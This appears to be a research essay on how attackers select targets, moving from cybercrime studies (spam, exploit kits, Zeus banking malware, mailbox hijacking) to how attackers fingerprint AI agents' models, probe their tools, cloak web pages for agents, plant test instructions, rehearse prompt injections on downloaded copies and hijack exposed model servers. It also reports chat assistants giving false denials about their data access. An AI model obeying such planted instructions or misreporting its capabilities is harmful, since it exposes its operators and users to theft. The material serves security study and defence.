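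The discussion so far assumes that every weak target is worth the same. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley (2010) considers targets whose values differ widely. He compares broadcast attacks, which he calls scalable, with targeted attacks, whose cost rises in proportion to the number of targets.

Spam reaches far more people than targeted attacks on the same budget. One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and brought in about $2,800. If that revenue only covered the campaign's costs, the same budget would let a targeted attacker spend an hour each on 386 people at the American minimum wage, or about one person for every 900,000 the spammer reached.

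An attack's return is the number of people attacked, times the share who fall for it, times the average value taken from each victim. Tailoring raises the share who fall for it, but probably not by enough to make up for attacking fewer people. In one experiment, generic phishing emails succeeded 16% of the time and personalised ones 72%, only 4.5 times as often.

The targeted attacker's position is better than the spam comparison suggests, because the spam campaign earned so little. The attacker would match it if about 7% of the 386 people lost $100 each. But Herley expects the position to get worse, because broadcast attackers steal so many passwords and hijack so many computers that the prices of both fall, while an hour of work on one victim costs as much as before. He concludes that targeted attackers have to find people who are worth much more than average.

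Choosing targets by value is profitable only if the value is concentrated and visible. Suppose an attacker could take a total of $1 million from 1,000 AI agents, and that attacking each one costs $2,000 and always works. If every agent can pay out $1,000, none is worth attacking. If ten can pay out $90,000 each and the rest about $100 each, the attacker can make $880,000 from those ten, but only by knowing which they are. An attacker who chooses at random still gets an average of $1,000 for every $2,000 spent.

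A target's value is often hard to judge from outside. A rich person's money may be difficult to steal, as Florêncio and Herley note, and few companies publish the spending limit of their AI purchasing agent. A cryptocurrency wallet is an exception, because on most blockchains anyone who knows its address can look up the balance.

When attackers can see how much they could take from each agent, they may pass over the weakest and attack a strong one. In the example, an attack costs $2,000. An agent that can pay out $90,000 is worth attacking even if its defences stop 95% of attempts, because the average return is $4,500, but an undefended agent with $100 to lose is not worth attacking. If automation cut the cost of an attack to $50, the $100 agent would be worth attacking too, and the attacker would no longer need to know which agents were rich.

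## How criminals have chosen their victims: evidence from cybercrime

Researchers have observed how some criminals choose targets, usually by infiltrating the criminals' networks or examining accounts the criminals had broken into. Most of this evidence dates from 2008 to 2014 and concerns spam, infected computers, online banking and stolen email accounts. The criminals sorted their victims a good deal, but rarely studied them individually before attacking. They mostly relied on checks a program could run, or looked for anything valuable after breaking in.

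### Spam: sending to everyone

*Spamalytics* (2008), by Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, covers three spam campaigns, including the one of 350 million emails that Herley compared with targeted attacks. All three were sent through Storm, a network of infected computers controlled by its operators. That campaign advertised a pharmacy, while the other two tried to get people to install Storm itself, disguised as postcard software. The researchers ran eight of the machines that relayed the operators' commands, and they altered the links in the spam that passed through them. Anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised website, where the researchers could count the visitors and see how many tried to buy something.

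| | Pharmacy | Postcard | April Fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 347.6 million | 83.7 million | 40.1 million |
| Accepted by the recipient's mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million | 10.1 million |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
| Tried to buy, or ran the program | 28 | 316 | 225 |
| Emails per success | 12.4 million | 265,000 | 178,000 |

A spam campaign with results like these can lose money even when each email costs very little to send. Spammers could hire someone to send a million emails for just under $80, so each pharmacy sale would have cost nearly $1,000 in sending fees. The average purchase was about $100, of which the spammer probably kept half. Kanich and colleagues therefore suspect that Storm's operators sent the pharmacy spam for their own profit, using machines they already controlled.

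The operators seem to have given little thought to who received the spam. The pharmacy list held only 214 million different addresses, so many people got the email more than once. Its mix of email providers was almost the same as in the other two campaigns. Americans received far more of the spam than people in any other country, although the United States had the lowest response rate of the countries compared, and India, Pakistan and Bulgaria had the highest. American customers might have spent more, but 28 buyers are too few to tell. The researchers also warn against applying the rates they measured to other campaigns.

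The Storm botnet sorted the computers it infected. Each computer tested whether outside machines could connect to it. If they could, it became eligible to relay orders. The other computers became workers and checked whether they could reach a mail server. Workers that couldn't reach one sent no spam, but the operators could still use them for other jobs, such as flooding a website with traffic.

### Exploit kits: a test before the attack

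A spammer sends an email before learning anything about the recipient. Criminals who attacked web browsers could inspect each browser before attacking, because it connected to them first. They used exploit kits, packages of attack programs that run on a web server. When a browser connected, the kit automatically identified its version, its plugins (such as Flash or Java) and the operating system, then chose an attack to match. If the targeted software was unpatched, the kit could install whatever malicious program the criminal had supplied.

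*Manufacturing Compromise* (Grier, Ballard and colleagues, 2012) analysed about 77,000 malicious web addresses that Google had detected. Many belonged to legitimate websites that criminals had tampered with. Over 47% of the sites where victims first landed led to an exploit kit. The true share may be higher, because another 49% led straight to a malicious program and the researchers couldn't tell whether a kit was involved. The most popular kit, Blackhole, cost $50 to rent for an hour or $500 for a month. Screenshots of its management page showed successful attacks on 9–14% of visitors.

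Most visitors were therefore useless to the attacker, but they cost very little. One service that passed visitors to Blackhole paid website owners $0.80 to $3.00 per thousand visits and told them to "Send it all". At Blackhole's success rates, that is roughly 0.6 to 3.3 cents per infected computer, excluding rent for the kit. Choosing visitors more carefully would have saved very little, since the kit sorted them automatically.

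Another service, Traffbiz, was more selective and targeted only visitors from Russia, presumably because its customers wanted Russian computers. It gave website owners a banner to display and paid them $1.60 per thousand visits from Russia. The banner sent those visitors to a Blackhole server, while visitors from elsewhere saw only an ordinary banner. Someone in France was therefore safe from this attack even with an outdated browser.

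Grier and colleagues describe how exploit kits selected an attack, but they didn't count the visitors the kits left alone. The success rates come from a few screenshots, so they may not be typical. Still, exploit kits are a clear precedent for automatic screening. A web page could sort visiting AI agents in much the same way if the agents revealed enough about themselves.

### What infected computers cost in different countries

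Pay-per-install services bought access to infected computers from some criminals and charged others to install programs on them. Caballero, Grier and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Pay-per-Install*, infiltrated four of these services. They wrote software that imitated newly infected computers and used it to collect more than a million malicious programs over six months, through connections in 15 countries.

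Buyers could choose where their victims lived. Services advertised a thousand installations in the United States or Britain for $100 to $180, and in other European countries for $20 to $160. A thousand in the least popular countries, mostly in Asia, cost $7 or $8. Infecting an American or British computer therefore cost roughly 12 to 26 times as much as infecting one in the cheapest countries. Supply may explain part of the gap, because prices also rise when few infected machines are for sale.

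Different buyers wanted victims in different countries. Rustock, which sent spam, turned up in all the countries studied, with no clear preference for any. Securitysuite, a fake antivirus program that charged people to remove infections they didn't have, went mainly to Europe and the United States. Gleishug, which made money from fake clicks on advertisements, went only to the United States. Caballero and colleagues point out that a spammer needs little more than an internet address to send from, while a seller of fake antivirus software needs victims who can read the warnings and use a payment method the seller accepts.

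A buyer had no guarantee of being the only criminal using a machine. When the researchers let one service's program run freely on a test computer, it brought in a collection of other malicious software in under ten minutes. This fits Florêncio and Herley's picture of several criminals competing for the same victim. Each new infection also made it more likely that the owner would notice and remove them all.

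Today, ransomware groups and the brokers who sell them access to company networks divide the work similarly. The brokers specialise in breaking in, and the groups decide which victims are worth paying for.

### Which banks Zeus attacked

Criminals who stole from bank accounts had to decide which banks to prepare for. Zeus, a malicious program widespread from 2007 to about 2012, recorded what people typed into their bank's website and could alter the pages they saw. Hutchings and Clayton (2017) explain in *Configuring Zeus* that Zeus needed a separate configuration file for each bank. The file listed the bank's web addresses and what to record or change, and writing one took skill.

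This cost gives criminals a reason to target large banks. Suppose a criminal controls 100,000 infected computers, a configuration file costs $500 and each infected customer is worth $5 on average. A bank used by 10% of the computers' owners would bring in $50,000, while a credit union used by 0.01% would bring in $50, less than the price of the file. The credit union would therefore not be worth attacking, even if its security were much worse than the bank's.

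*Why Them?* (Tajalizadehkhoob, Asghari and colleagues, 2014) examined the targets named in the instructions that attackers had sent to infected machines. About a fifth of the banks drew more than 80% of the attacks.

Criminals also targeted small institutions. *Small brands in Zeus* (Warner, 2014) describes a copy of Zeus, spread by a fake voicemail message in December 2013, in which researchers found a very long list of credit unions. Dell SecureWorks, a security company, counted more than 900 financial institutions in over 65 countries among the targets of banking malware in 2013. One likely reason is that criminals didn't have to write every configuration file themselves. On the forums that Hutchings and Clayton studied, they shared, sold, traded and stole them. If a criminal can get a credit union's file for almost nothing, attacking it can be worthwhile even for $50.

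Other criminals concentrated on the richest accounts. The group behind GameOver Zeus, a later version of the Zeus malware, specialised in taking over companies' bank accounts. *GameOver Zeus Badguys And Backends* (2015) puts the losses at about $100 million and says the true figure is probably higher.

A list of targets is weak evidence of why criminals chose them. A large bank has more customers with infected computers, so criminals can use the same file against more people. It may also have richer customers, or weak controls on transfers. Separating these explanations would require comparing the targeted banks with similar banks that nobody attacked.

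### Three minutes in a mailbox

The value of an email account is hard to judge from outside. In *Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion* (2014), Bursztein, Benko and colleagues studied criminals who broke into Google accounts one at a time. These manual hijackings were rare, at about nine per million active users per day. The hijackers seem to have got most of the passwords by phishing, or tricking people into typing them on a fake page or sending them by email.

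After logging in, hijackers spent an average of three minutes deciding whether an account was worth using. Most searched the owner's mail. The most common search was "wire transfer" (14.4% of searches), followed by "bank" (11.9%), while "password" made up only 0.6%. Hijackers also looked through the contacts to see how many people they could approach. They left unpromising accounts alone and spent another 15 to 20 minutes on each promising one, working out how to make money from it, typically by asking the owner's friends for an emergency loan.

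The check was worthwhile because it saved hijackers from working on accounts that weren't worth exploiting. Suppose one account in five is worth exploiting, the check always identifies it, and the later work takes 17.5 minutes per account. A hijacker who checks first spends 15 minutes checking five accounts and 17.5 minutes working on the good one, for a total of 32.5 minutes. Working through all five without checking takes 87.5 minutes. The check saves time unless more than about 83% of accounts are worth exploiting.

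The hijackers treated this as routine work. Google briefly watched five of them, who kept the same hours, took lunch together and followed the same timetable for trying new passwords and continuing existing scams. Hijackers also tried new passwords quickly. When the researchers entered 200 fake passwords on phishing pages, hijackers tried a fifth of them within 30 minutes and half within seven hours.

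Bursztein and colleagues don't report how many accounts the hijackers abandoned. Their main sample of 575 accounts came from people who had asked Google for help recovering an account. People might never have noticed that a hijacker had searched their account and left it alone, so the sample probably contains too few abandoned accounts.

In the study's sample of 100 phishing forms, more than 99% of the email addresses people entered ended in ".edu", the domain used mostly by American universities. The researchers suggest that more phishing reached these addresses because universities filtered spam less effectively than large email providers. Criminals may also have targeted universities. The forms were all on Google's own service, so phishing pages elsewhere may have caught different people.

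Contacts of hijacked users were much more likely to be hijacked themselves. The researchers followed 3,000 of these contacts and 3,000 randomly chosen users for 60 days, and found 36 times as many hijackings among the contacts. That multiple is imprecise because, at nine hijackings per million users per day, a random group of 3,000 would have only one or two in 60 days. But the difference is too large to be chance. Hijackers had the contacts' addresses, and both people and spam filters tend to trust email from a familiar sender.

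Most hijackers did little to tailor their messages at this stage. In 65% of cases they sent at most five messages from the account, each to many people. In the 6% of cases where they wrote to fewer than ten people, the messages tended to be more personal. The researchers suggest that some groups expected a better return from the extra work.

### Reusing an old attack

Criminals also choose their methods, and this affects whose weaknesses matter. Allodi and Massacci's argument that mass attackers ignore most software flaws depends on the cost of writing an exploit, which is a program that takes advantage of a flaw. Their attacker is "work-averse" and keeps using an old exploit for as long as it brings in enough money. In simplified form, a new exploit is worth writing only if

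c < r·(n′ − n).

Here c is the cost of the new exploit, r is the revenue from each computer, n is the number of computers on which the old exploit still works, and n′ is the number on which the new one would work.

For example, suppose a new exploit would cost $20,000 to write and would work on a million computers that bring in ten cents each. While the attacker's old exploit still works on 900,000 of them, the new one would add only $10,000, so the attacker waits. Once updates have cut that number below 800,000, the new exploit is worth writing. A second flaw in the same version of a program usually adds almost nothing, because it affects the same computers as the first.

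In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) tested these ideas on attacks that Symantec's security software had detected on more than a million computers, with up to three years of records for each. They looked at pairs of attacks on the same computer. If attackers avoid unnecessary work, the two attacks should usually exploit the same flaw, less often flaws in two different versions of a program, and least often two flaws in the same version.

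Repeated use of the same flaw was the most common pattern in all four software categories studied. The results for browser plugins matched the whole prediction. For server programs, the two less common patterns were too close in frequency to rank.

Attackers often used two flaws in the same version of Internet Explorer, which seemed to contradict the prediction. A single pair of flaws in version 7 caused the whole effect. The code for one exploit was little more than a rearrangement of the other's code, so adding the second took attackers almost no extra work. This fits the theory well, although the researchers found the explanation only after they had seen the exception.

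Attackers changed methods slowly. A second attack was more likely to use a new flaw than the old one only if it came more than about 800 days after the first. Even attacks 1,000 days apart used the same exploit about 20% of the time.

Attackers' aversion to work may not be the only reason exploits are scarce. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that few people may be able to write them, or that attackers may struggle to find suppliers for the other parts of an attack. They doubt that a small number of developers explains the pattern, since many sellers compete in underground markets. The records come from one company's customers, and they don't identify the attacker, so the researchers couldn't follow any one criminal's decisions.

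The data are also old, covering 2009 to 2012. Between 2010 and 2017, exploits for newly published flaws reached one large Russian criminal market increasingly quickly. If AI makes exploits easier to write, attackers will have less reason to wait. The same logic could apply to prompt injection, since attackers whose existing text still works on a widely used model have little reason to write new text, even if the model has other weaknesses.

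### Which traits predicted an attack

Exposure mattered in nearly every case. People received spam because their address was on a list, and encountered exploit kits because they visited an unsafe website. The contacts of hijacked users were exposed because criminals had gained access to the users' address books. But exposure is hard to separate from weakness. Poor spam filters at universities would have let more phishing through, and the people who received it may also have been easier to fool. The contacts of hijacked users may have shared their friends' habits, which would have put them at higher risk even if nobody had singled them out.

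Criminals most clearly selected victims by weakness when a program could detect it, as exploit kits did. In the other cases, weakness affected who became a victim more than whom the criminals approached. Storm's operators sent more spam to the United States than to any other country, even though Americans were the least likely to respond. The work-averse attackers looked for weaknesses that many computers shared, so a computer with an unusual flaw might have been safer than one with an equally serious but common flaw.

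Value and ease of cashing out are the hardest pair to tell apart. An American computer may have been expensive because its owner was rich, or because the owner could read English and pay by a method the criminals accepted. A hijacker who searched for "wire transfer" was looking both for money and for a way to move it.

The pay-per-install services offer the best comparison. The Rustock spam bot and the fake antivirus program spread through the same market in the same month, so their operators had similar computers to choose from. Only the fake antivirus operators needed victims who could pay them, and they concentrated on richer countries. How easily they could collect money therefore probably influenced their choice, though they also had more to gain from a wealthy victim than a spammer did.

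Most of these studies began with attacks that had already happened, so it is hard to know why other targets escaped. A better test would offer criminals targets that differ in only one trait, such as bank accounts with the same security but different balances. The study that planted fake Google passwords measured how quickly hijackers responded, but didn't vary the accounts to see which ones they preferred.

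The mailbox study may be the most useful guide to how attackers would treat AI agents whose permissions outsiders can't see. An attacker might break into many of these agents with a low-effort broadcast attack, then check what each can reach before spending time on it. A company whose agent has little worth stealing could still suffer the break-in, even if the attacker soon lost interest.

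## How an attacker can tell one agent from another

An exploit kit could quickly identify a visitor's browser and choose an attack to match. To sort AI agents the same way, an attacker needs to know which model an agent runs, whether it will follow a stranger's instructions, and whether access to it is worth anything. These are only loosely related, and an agent that obeys every planted instruction may have nothing to steal. Most probes reveal only one of the three.

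### What servers and models report about themselves

Many programs send their name and version to anyone who connects. Security testers call reading this information "banner grabbing". It takes a single request and may be all an attacker needs for an ordinary break-in. It fails if the owner has hidden the version or fixed a flaw without changing the version number.

Asking a language model for its name is much less reliable. Yan, Huang and Duan (2026), in *CAPTA*, asked each of 25 models ten times to identify itself, and only 20 of the 250 answers (8%) were exactly right. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the name of an OpenAI model all ten times. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, explain that a model may give the wrong name because developers often train models on text written by other companies' models. Other models give only the name of their family, and an operator can instruct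 any model to use a false name.

A wrong answer can still help an attacker identify a model if the model gives it consistently. For example, a false name that only one model gives identifies that model as well as its true name would.

### Fingerprinting a model from its answers

Fingerprinting means identifying a model from its responses. Pasquini and colleagues do this with eight questions, which they chose by searching about 50 candidates for the combination that worked best. A good question draws different answers from different models, but similar answers from the same model whatever instructions its operator has added. Some of their questions are about the model's origins. Others are requests that it will refuse, because the wording of a refusal is distinctive.

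The attacker sends the eight questions and collects the answers. A standard program converts each question and each answer into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning. A small neural network then combines the lists and picks the most likely of 42 model versions. To train this network, the researchers ran every model in 75 simulated applications with different instructions and settings. The network identified the right version 95.3% of the time in tests on applications with instructions not used in training. Three questions were enough to reach 90% accuracy.

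New models appear constantly, so another version of the method stores a signature for each model and looks for the closest match. An attacker can add a model by questioning it and storing its signature, without retraining the network. This version was right 81% of the time on models it had not been trained on. The method also reached about 90% accuracy with 30 everyday requests chosen at random, which an operator would struggle to distinguish from normal use.

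LLMmap did less well in later tests. In *AdaptPrint*, Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) set up 12 models as specialised services, such as a shopping assistant and a database helper. LLMmap picked the right model from 27 candidates only 36.6% of the time. The ten sets of instructions they took from public collections were on average more than eight times as long as the six they borrowed from the earlier study. The questions were also easy to spot. An automatic filter judged 133 of 144 off-topic for the service receiving them.

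Li and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and their comparison put LLMmap at a disadvantage because they collected its reference answers under a single general instruction. With references from many kinds of service, and only the 12 models to choose from, LLMmap reached 57.4% accuracy. An attacker's accuracy therefore depends a good deal on how closely the reference answers match the target's set-up. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested LLMmap on a different task, identifying the parent model of each of 22 suspect models, and reports that it ranked the right parent first for only five.

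In the rival method, the attacker asks the service questions about its subject. The attacker then gives the service's answers to each candidate model, has the model continue them or respond to a follow-up question, and looks for the closest match. This identified the right model 80.6% of the time, at about 4.4 cents per target. It could fail on a service that sends different questions to different models.

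The simplest method uses one-word answers. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, repeatedly asked 94 models to name a colour, a smell, a poet and so on, and counted how often each model gave each answer. To identify an unknown model, he adds up

log P(answer | model)

over all its answers for each candidate, and picks the candidate with the highest total. For example, if one model answers "petrichor" 75% of the time when asked for a smell and another does so 5% of the time, that answer favours the first model by 15 to 1. A second answer with the same ratio raises the odds to 225 to 1. Ten answers identified the right model 54.5% of the time and 40 answers 92.5%.

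Adding a short instruction, such as a name for the assistant to use, lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points. Parikh made 36,918 calls to commercial providers of open models for $7.20, so 40 answers cost less than a cent. But a company's assistant may decline to answer such questions, just as it might reject LLMmap's. The method also identifies an unlisted model as its nearest relative on the list, and it can confuse a model whose step-by-step reasoning is switched off with an older one. An attacker could still learn something about an unlisted model, such as its family. Bruckner's *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compared single-word answers from 165 models and put a model in the right family 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance.

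Another clue is the number of tokens a provider bills for. A one-line question was billed as 12 tokens on GPT-4o and 1,247 on Grok 4.7, which suggests that the Grok service adds a long hidden text to every message. But only the customer sees the bill, so this clue is little use against somebody else's agent. Token counts are also a weak test of which family a model belongs to. The method in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) was perfect on the data used to develop it, but recognised only half of the pairs of related models it could assess in new data.

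### Asking about tools and rules

A fingerprint doesn't show what an agent can do, but an attacker can often find out by asking it. Akamai, which sells a firewall for AI applications, asked assistants on more than 170 websites simple questions. All the assistants were built by specialist chatbot vendors, so these assistants were probably better protected than most.

| Subject of the question | Questions answered | Content of the answers |
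|---|---|---|
| What the assistant can do | 85% | Tasks, products and workflows |
| What it must refuse | 40% | Types of forbidden request |
| Whether it can search documents | 54% | All said yes |
| Whether other systems feed its documents automatically | 56% | 37% of answers said yes |
| Whether it can reach confidential data | 73% | None said yes |
| Whether it can act through tools | 45% | 24% of answers said yes |

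The assistants were guarded when asked directly about secrets, but often gave away information that would help an attacker plan. For example, an attacker who learns that support tickets automatically enter an assistant's documents may be able to plant an instruction by filing a ticket. A list of forbidden requests helps the attacker choose wording that won't trigger a refusal.

These probes take a few messages per target and some work to interpret the replies. Their accuracy is hard to judge, because models can claim abilities they don't have and Akamai doesn't report how often the answers were true. The denials about confidential data were clearly unreliable, because some assistants that denied having any offered to perform tasks that required it. An attacker therefore learns more about an agent's value from the tasks it offers to perform than from its answers about its data.

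Operators can't easily stop giving out this information. A customer who wants to change a booking needs to know whether the assistant can do it.

### Pages that recognise visiting agents

The owner of a web page can examine any agent that opens it. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes a web server that checks each visitor and sends agents a different page from the one people see, a trick called cloaking. The server looks for signs such as a browser setting that indicates automated control, an identifying name published by the agent's developer, or an internet address in a data centre. People and security scanners receive a harmless page, so they are unlikely to notice the attack.

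An attacker needs almost no resources to run such a check on each visit. Zychlinski tried it on an internal website with the coding tool Cursor, running on each of three models from 2025. The attack worked with all three, but the test was too small to show how often a server would mistake a person for an agent or fail to detect one.

Agents that use an ordinary browser are harder to spot. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven browsing agents with human visitors on tasks such as booking a flight. The agents' browsers often looked alike, but the agents typed, scrolled and moved the mouse differently from people and from each other. A program trained on these differences detected all seven agents, while commercial bot detection from the web security company Cloudflare detected one. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) combines such behaviour with technical details of how the agent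 connects to the site.

Recognising an agent product doesn't necessarily reveal its model, since many products can run on several. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the model with a classifier that used only clicks, scrolls and pauses. A hidden script recorded 14 models as they looked up facts and shopped online. The most recognisable model had an F1 score of 96% on one task, but the average over all models and tasks was about 75%. F1 combines the share of a model's visits that the classifier recognises with the share of its identifications of that model that are correct.

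This method needs a fairly long visit. The average F1 score was 27% after 10 recorded events, 56% after 50 and 72% after 100, so an attacker would learn little from an agent that opens a page only to read one fact. The classifier's accuracy also fell to near chance when the same models ran in different browser-control software. Training it on both kinds of software restored most of its accuracy, but an attacker would have to prepare for every common combination of software and model.

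Yan and colleagues found a much quicker way to identify the model behind an agent. When an agent requests information from their test website, the site first presents multiple-choice questions as a security check, like those used to tell people from bots. The questions have no right answer, but models differ in their preferences. Asked to choose a colour of the rainbow, for example, one model may pick red and another blue. Ten questions were enough to pick out the correct model from 25 candidates 99% of the time.

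In tests with four real agent programs and seven models, identification was 94.1% accurate with ten answers and 99.7% accurate with 30 answers collected over three visits. Accuracy was lowest with OpenClaw, one of the four programs, possibly because it warns its model not to trust outside content. Claude Sonnet 5 running in OpenClaw was identified only 67% of the time with ten answers, but 96.5% of the time with 30.

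None of the agents refused the check when the website came as an add-on that mentioned the check in advance. Agents that connected in other ways sometimes needed their user's approval first. Preparing the questions cost about $485, and adding a new model costs $5 to $17. Each identification costs 5 to 14 cents, which the agent's owner pays because the agent's model answers the questions.

### A test instruction

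The most direct way to test whether an agent obeys planted instructions is to plant a harmless one, such as a hidden request in a web page or email to open a particular web address. If the agent follows the request instead of treating the text only as information, it contacts the attacker's server, revealing that it obeys planted instructions. Alibaba Cloud's tool relied on the same behavior when its error messages included a request for agents to send back their name and model.

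Sending a test instruction is the closest counterpart to the "Nigerian" scam email, because recipients identify themselves as targets by how they respond. It also tests vulnerability directly, so the attacker doesn't need to know which model an agent uses. But the absurd email selects people who are likely to pay, whereas an agent that obeys a test instruction may have nothing to steal.

An agent's silence is weak evidence that it is safe. The agent may never have read the text, may be unable to contact outside addresses, or may have ignored the instruction by chance.

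A response can also mislead the attacker, because an agent that agrees to something harmless may still refuse to send money. Suppose 100 agents in 1,000 would follow a harmful instruction. If a harmless test gets a response from 60 of them and from 180 of the other 900, only a quarter of the agents that respond are vulnerable. A test that looks more dangerous might get a response from 50 of the vulnerable agents and only nine of the others, which raises the share to 85%. The second test gives the attacker a shorter but better list, as the absurd email does, but it is also more likely to alert a watchful owner.

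In Zychlinski's experiment, the page shown to agents demanded a secret key from the user's computer as proof of identity. An agent that hands over the key shows that it is vulnerable and, in the same step, gives the attacker something worth stealing.

### Rehearsing on a copy

Someone attacking an AI agent, unlike someone scamming a person, can often practise on the model the target uses, by downloading it if its developer has published it or by renting access if not. Pasquini and colleagues demonstrated this on a simulated chat assistant that could search the web. They identified its model with their eight questions, downloaded a copy, and used a program to search for text that would make the copy follow planted instructions. They then put that text on a simulated web page, and when the assistant read the page, it recommended a made-up cryptocurrency. They had contacted the assistant only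 to ask the eight questions and to carry out the attack.

An attacker who rehearses on a copy of the target's model can fail without alerting the target's owner, although the provider of a rented model can see the attempts. The attacker can repeat an attack hundreds of times to measure how often it works, then use it against every deployment of that model. Rehearsal also partly solves Herley's Catch-22, in which an attacker needs many past victims to learn to recognise new ones. The attacker can produce as many examples of success and failure as they are willing to pay for, but these only show whether the model obeys.

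The copy lacks everything the operator has built around the model. Private instructions can change how the model behaves, and even the short ones in Parikh's test made models harder to recognise. The attacker also can't see which tools and permissions the real agent has, or who is monitoring it.

*From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026) uses a fictional AI travel agent to show why telling agents apart matters. The attacker plans to get a ticket without paying by giving the agent a fake payment record. To do this, the attacker must know the agent's payment rule, the names of its tools and the exact format of a payment record. The attacker has to learn these details from the live agent, and makes a genuine booking to see a real record. The attack also requires the number of a current flight offer, which expires soon after each search, so the attacker can't prepare everything in advance.

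In Amit's example, the attacker gets the ticket because the booking system never checks the payment. If the system looked up the payment number in the company's payment records, the same attack would fail even though the model had accepted the fake. An attacker who had practised only on a copy of the model could not know about that check.

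## What has been recorded of attackers probing and baiting AI systems

Records of how attackers approach AI systems come from security companies, which run decoys (fake targets that log what attackers do), and from researchers, who search copies of the public web for planted instructions. In the decoy logs, attackers sort exposed servers on a large scale, mostly to find computing power and login keys. Most of the planted instructions go to every visitor. There is very little evidence that anyone chooses agents by how well they resist prompt injection.

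### Easy questions for exposed servers

GreyNoise, a company that tracks internet scanning, ran decoys imitating Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer. The decoys logged 91,403 sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. Two internet addresses produced 80,469 of these in the eleven days from 28 December. They requested more than 73 models by name, covering every major developer, and sent the following prompts most often.

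| Prompt | Times sent |
|---|---|
| "hi" | 32,716 |
| How many states the United States has | 27,778 |
| The same question, plus today's date and the model's name | 17,979 |
| Nothing at all | 8,073 |
| How many times "r" appears in "strawberry" | 2,024 |

(The counts add up to more than 80,469, presumably because some sessions contained several prompts.)

Any reply shows that the server runs a model and will answer strangers, so what most of the answers say hardly matters. GreyNoise thinks the senders chose harmless questions to avoid setting off alarms, and that they were looking for misconfigured proxies, which pass requests on to a paid service at the owner's expense.

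GreyNoise plausibly attributes the campaign to a professional attacker who was building a list of targets, because both addresses had a history of attempts to exploit known software flaws, more than 200 in all. The company also calls the 80,000 requests an investment, which is less convincing because any laptop could send them at that rate, about five a minute. But GreyNoise could only see requests to its own decoys, and the same machines may have sent requests to many other servers.

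Stevens (2026), in *How many states are there in the United States?*, reported finding the same question in decoy logs at the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks for a security training organisation. He thought the senders were looking for open models to use, not necessarily to exploit.

Between 22 February and 3 June 2026, Zenity Labs ran decoys imitating four programs, including Ollama and LiteLLM. About 60,000 requests, from 235 addresses, only checked whether a server was working. Some 31,000 requests, from about 1,000 addresses, read the server's list of installed models. Only 446 requests, from 57 addresses, asked a model to identify itself. Scanners read the list about 70 times as often as they asked a model, and the list is more reliable because models often get their own names wrong.

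Two addresses sent nearly 44,000 greetings between them, probably most of the 60,000. One sent "Hi" to each of eight models 2,619 times. The other sent "hello" to 31 models, in about 23,000 requests, while trying 40 different login keys. A single greeting would have shown that a model worked, but the first address averaged about 26 per model per day over the whole period. That rate would suit someone checking every hour that a server was still available. Careless automation could also explain the repetition, and Zenity doesn't report the timing of the greetings.

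Some visitors went further and tested what the system could do by asking it to do sums, call tools, list files or reveal its instructions. Zenity does not report how many of these tests there were, although they would be the best evidence of whether attackers look for agents with useful permissions.

Attempts to break in were much rarer than probes. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 600 attack requests from eight addresses in the six weeks after the disclosure of one LiteLLM flaw, and almost 3,000 from more than 20 addresses against another. That is roughly one attempt for every 25 probes, although the periods may not match. The ratio could mean that attackers probe widely and attack selectively, or that many people who scan never attack anyone.

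### What attackers do with a model they find

Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, published in August 2026, comes closest to showing an intruder making a choice. Some of Wiz's decoy LiteLLM proxies still had the default master key. Intruders who got in with that key asked the model behind the proxy to reply with only its name. Wiz says the answer helps them decide whether to steal the owner's key, run their own requests at the owner's expense or move on.

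The sequence resembles the hijackers' three-minute search of a mailbox. However, Wiz infers the intruders' decision from the question they asked. It doesn't report how many intruders left or whether they behaved differently when the decoy gave a different answer.

Other criminals resell the access. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, a report by Cohen and Fogel (2026) for Pillar Security, describes 35,000 attack sessions that the company's decoys logged over 40 days from December 2025. According to Techzine, the operation used one set of machines to search for exposed servers and a second, linked to a marketplace called silver.inc, to test whether the servers worked. The marketplace then sold access to models from more than 30 providers at 40–60% below the normal price, taking payment in cryptocurrency or through PayPal.

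A reseller has a reason to test servers first, because customers won't keep paying for access that doesn't work. Testing costs the reseller almost nothing, and the victim pays full price for whatever the customers use. Techzine reports that the attackers found targets through Shodan and Censys, search engines that list internet-connected devices, and that attempts began within hours of a server being listed.

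Some intruders want the model to run their own attacks. A second report by Zenity Labs describes three operators who connected attack software to its decoys in spring 2026:

- One sent the full instructions for Strix, an AI agent that tests websites for weaknesses, and directed it at a real French auction site.
- Another supplied 150 hacking tools from a collection called HexStrike AI, after first listing the models installed on the server.
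- The third connected OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with instructions designed to stop the model from refusing work on reverse-engineering websites.

*Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) covers a tool that Symantec described in October 2026. The tool looks for unprotected AI models and uses them to plan further break-ins, steal credentials and install cryptocurrency miners, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. According to *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026), the operators probably hijack models so that somebody else pays, they stay anonymous, and no provider can ban their account. Stolen API keys serve the same purpose, and *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a hacking tool sold in criminal forums runs on them.

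These attackers' ideal target is a strong model behind a weak login. Zenity points out that a large, capable or uncensored model is valuable in itself, and a model that can plan a break-in is more useful to them than one that can't. A company that upgrades its model but leaves the server open may therefore become more attractive to them, even if the new model is much better at resisting injection.

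The attackers' checks were also shallow. Symantec's decoy received the tool's entire working instructions, including about 74 tool definitions, because the tool's operators mistook the decoy for a real model. The HexStrike operator looked at the list of installed models and was still fooled. Both had tested whether a server answered, which a decoy does as well as a real server. These were attackers' false positives in Herley's sense, and besides wasting requests, they gave security companies a copy of the attackers' methods.

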